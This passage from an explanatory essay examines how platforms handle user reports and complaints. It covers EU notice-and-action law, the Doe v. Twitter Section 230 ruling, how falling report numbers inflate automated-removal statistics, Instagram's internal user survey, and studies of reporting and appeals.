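Under Article 16(3), as quoted by Hannes Snellman, a notice "shall be considered to give rise to actual knowledge" of a specific item if it allows a diligent provider to identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". If a user links to a post and explains that the third photo is a price list for cocaine, the notice creates knowledge because a diligent reviewer would see the problem at once. A notice in which the user only calls the same account "dodgy" and links to nothing would not create knowledge. The daughter's notice about the carer's advertisement probably wouldn't either,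 since the post itself contains nothing visibly illegal.

This test depends on what the notice contains and what a diligent company would have concluded from it. The wording doesn't require a person to have read the notice. The phrase "shall be considered" also makes it difficult for a platform to argue that only people can have actual knowledge. On the more natural reading, a clear notice counts as actual knowledge even if software closes it or it expires in a queue.

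A July 2026 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice gives this reading some support. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over gambling videos on YouTube. Google had examined the creator's channels before agreeing to share advertising revenue with him. The court held that such an examination, "whether automated or carried out by natural persons", gives a platform specific knowledge of the essential content (kanzlei.biz, *EuGH*, 2026). The Italian court must still check whether Google could reasonably have been unaware of the channels' theme (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Multimedia platforms*, 2026).

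The ruling doesn't settle what happens to a user's notice that only a machine has read. It concerned an older directive and a commercial partnership, and the examination went beyond YouTube's standard checks. The Court also said that neither a third party's notice nor the use of detection software is enough by itself to remove a platform's exemption. But in *The hosting defence*, Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) conclude that platforms can't keep the exemption merely because an automated system did the review. They expect that UK courts, which aren't bound by the ruling, might still find it persuasive.

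Losing the exemption doesn't by itself make a platform liable. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) explains that the person suing must still show that the platform broke some other EU or national law. She may also have to show that she sent her notice through the right channel. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)* asks whether every notice triggers the duty to decide diligently, or only one sent through the official form. If only the form counts, a warning typed into a support chatbot might not trigger that duty.

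These rules give platforms a reason to prefer vague notices. If a form has no box for an explanation, many of the reports it collects would not establish that the platform knew about the problem, and neither would a report that someone abandons before sending. The best safeguard is Article 16's requirement for a usable form, so the European Commission's case against Meta's forms was partly about what Meta could later claim not to have known.

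### Ignored reports in US courts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects US online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. As a result, a platform that ignores a complaint often isn't liable for the content it leaves up. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (Forrest, 2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar two claims about reporting.

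Two boys said that a trafficker had coerced them into making sexual images and that a video of them later appeared on Twitter, now X. The court had to take their account as true at this stage. One of the boys reported the video and, when Twitter asked, sent identification to confirm that he was in it. His mother reported it too. About a week later, Twitter told him that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation. It removed them nine days after his first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security stepped in. By then, the posts had over 150,000 views.

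The court rejected the claim that Twitter should have blocked the video while it investigated, because deciding what stays up is a publisher's job. But it allowed a claim that the reporting system was defective. According to the boys, the form for child abuse material was separate from the ordinary report button, required a Twitter account, and couldn't be used for private messages. Twitter could fix those faults without monitoring or removing content, so the claim doesn't treat the company as a publisher.

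The other surviving claim is for negligence per se, in which breaking a statute serves as evidence of negligence. The statute here requires online services to report child abuse material to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The boys' evidence that Twitter had this knowledge was its own statement that it had "reviewed the content".

That claim gives companies an incentive to leave reports unread, because a company could be worse off for reading a report and getting it wrong than for not reading it. The boys argued only that Twitter had to pass the material on once it knew about it, not that it had to review reports. If Twitter had told them that it was too busy to look, as Facebook told many of its users, the claim would have been much weaker. The claim about the defective form partly solves this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone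 having read the report.

Neither claim has succeeded yet. The court decided only that Section 230 doesn't block them and sent the case back. In *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, law professor Eric Goldman objects that reporting can't be separated from publishing, since people send notices to get a publisher to change its mind. He expects every future plaintiff to complain of a deficient reporting system. He has a point, because anyone whose report failed can think of a better form. A court could limit such claims by requiring plaintiffs to show that a specific fault stopped their report. That may be hard for the boys, whose reports did reach Twitter. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal on the claims they had lost, according to its docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026).

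Companies can also become liable if they promise to deal with complaints and then fail to do so. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee assured her that the company would act. The Ninth Circuit blocked her negligence claim but let her sue over the broken promise. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the same court allowed misrepresentation claims against an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban abusers. The plaintiffs said the company had ignored requests for help. These rulings protect people who relied on such promises, but they also give cautious companies a reason not to make them.

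A deadline that starts when the report arrives avoids both difficulties, because leaving the report unread past the deadline is itself a breach. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from receiving a valid request to act on it, whether or not anyone opens it. Westpac's penalty likewise covered hardship forms that never reached the team responsible for them.

### How fewer complaints produce better figures

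Suppose users of a platform post 10,000 harmful items a month. Software removes 3,000 before anyone complains. Users report some of the rest, and staff remove half of what users report. The company then adds several steps to its reporting form, and the number of reports falls by three-quarters.

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed by software first | 3,000 | 3,000 |
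| Reported by users | 2,000 | 500 |
| Removed after a report | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share of removals made by software first | 75% | 92% |
| Harmful posts left up | 6,000 | 6,750 |

The software is no better than before and 750 more harmful posts stay up, but complaints have fallen by 75% and the company can announce that its software now finds 92% of the posts the company removes. Closing 1,500 reports unread would raise that percentage in the same way.

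If the Wall Street Journal's account of Facebook's changes to user reporting is right, something like this seems to have happened there in 2019, the year of the cost memo. Meta more recently gave the same type of figure when it said it had removed 92% of scam ads before anyone reported them. That percentage could be high because Meta's software is excellent or because users have given up reporting.

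A fall in complaints can also be good news. The company may have removed harmful posts sooner, or the longer form may have mainly discouraged trivial complaints. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on reports, such as a random sample of posts or a survey of users.

### Instagram's survey of its own users

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, worked as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the difference between what users experienced and what they reported. The email became public in 2023, when Béjar testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

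According to his email, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience on the app in the previous seven days. Only 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content removed. Of every 10,000 people with a bad experience, about 100 reported it and two got the content removed, so Instagram's complaints left out about 9,900 of them.

In the company's survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The 1% and 2% figures cover users in general, so they don't show how many of these teenagers reported the advances.

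Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions and its own measurements of rule-breaking content capture different things, and that it acts on both. It also pointed to more than 30 tools it had introduced for teenagers and their families. The two measures do differ, because a post can make someone miserable without breaking any rule. Removing such a post may not be the right response. People may also misremember when something happened, or block the sender and see no need to report. The figures therefore don't mean that Instagram missed 99% of violations.

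But Meta's distinction also means that a low rate of rule-breaking content can't refute the survey. A man who sends a 14-year-old a series of friendly messages may not break a rule in any of them, even though she knows what he wants. The survey is now five years old, and Instagram has since introduced restricted accounts for teenagers, so the rates may be very different today. The survey also measured experiences and reporting, not accountability, but it was valuable because it gave executives a figure they couldn't have got from any reporting form.

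### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes one way blame goes to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its company. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. In a complaint channel, the equivalent would be a reviewer who has to approve 300 closures an hour and loses her job when one of the closed reports turns out to contain a death threat.

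Dan Davies describes a different failure, which he calls an accountability sink, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A decision comes from a rule or a system, so the person it hurts can't find anyone who made it or could change it. Her objection has no effect, and the organisation learns nothing from it. Automatically closing a report can create an accountability sink if the closure notice comes from an address that doesn't accept replies.

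Both ideas are based on selected cases, which can't show how common either failure is. A Canadian ruling is a small test of both. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

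In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

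No employee took the blame, so this wasn't a moral crumple zone. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which would have created an accountability sink. The case is direct evidence of accountability because the airline had to explain itself and pay. It shows that automating an answer doesn't necessarily transfer responsibility for it.

But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and most people with a missed report would find it hard to use. Moffatt had a screenshot, a definite loss, and the patience to pursue several hundred dollars. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false statement that someone relied on. The ChatGPT user in Pennsylvania who was told that help was coming might make a similar argument if the delay had caused a loss, but a filter that closes a report without replying makes no statement to rely on. In the invented bank example, the daughter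 saw the chat but her mother lost the money, so neither would easily fit the tribunal's reasoning.

A good defence of impersonal rules is that they treat people alike. When staff can make exceptions, they may make them for people with connections, like the journalist in the Oversight Board's case whose contacts at Meta got death threats removed. An organisation could keep the rule and still hold people responsible for it by recording who chose the threshold and who set the staff budget, and by giving appeals staff a way to send those people the cases that went wrong. The reviewer would then be responsible only for the reports she had time to read.

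### Whether silence stops people reporting

People who expect nothing to happen have less reason to report. In the Australian survey of financial complaints, many of those who did not complain said this was why. For *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Zhang, Montague and Jhaver asked social media users how they came to expect nothing to happen.

They interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had all reported a post within the past month. Several said that platforms had ignored their reports or promised action that never came. Some of these people said they had become less likely to report. One had learned to "pick and choose" which posts to report. Another did not report a post about a sexual assault victim because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion.

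The lack of a response also misled three participants, who assumed that the platform had removed a post because it no longer appeared in their feeds. Others found their own ways to get a response. One "liked" offensive posts, hoping that they would go viral and attract enough reports to force a review. If many people did this, the filter would help spread the content they wanted removed. Participants suggested tracking reports like parcels, so that people could see when the platform had received a report, what stage it had reached, and what the platform decided.

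The interviews show how ignored reports can discourage people, but not how often. Participants described their own intentions, and nobody checked what they did later. Many still thought reporting was worthwhile, and some considered it a duty. The interviews may also have missed the most discouraged people, because anyone who had given up reporting altogether couldn't take part.

An appeal process would not necessarily restore people's trust either. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several appeal designs in an online experiment. Participants judged unfavourable moderation decisions made by software. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made participants feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants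 challenged the particular decision, as well as the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons et al., 2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest process. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because someone can prefer a human reviewer without thinking better of a system that offers one.

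Vaccaro and colleagues measured whether decisions seemed accountable, and Lyons and colleagues measured preferences and perceived fairness, but neither experiment measured accountability itself. A courteous reviewer might do well on such measures while rejecting every appeal. To measure accountability, researchers would have to record whether the organisation reversed wrong decisions, compensated people or changed the filter. Both studies also concerned people subject to a decision, who may react differently from people who reported someone else.

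A platform could find out fairly easily whether people stop reporting when their reports get no reply. It could take 20,000 people whose reports it had rejected and randomly choose half to receive a short explanation and the name of an outside dispute body. If 12% of that group and 10% of the others reported something else in the next six months, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Staff would also need to check how many of the new reports were valid, because getting more reports would do little good if the extra ones were all weak.
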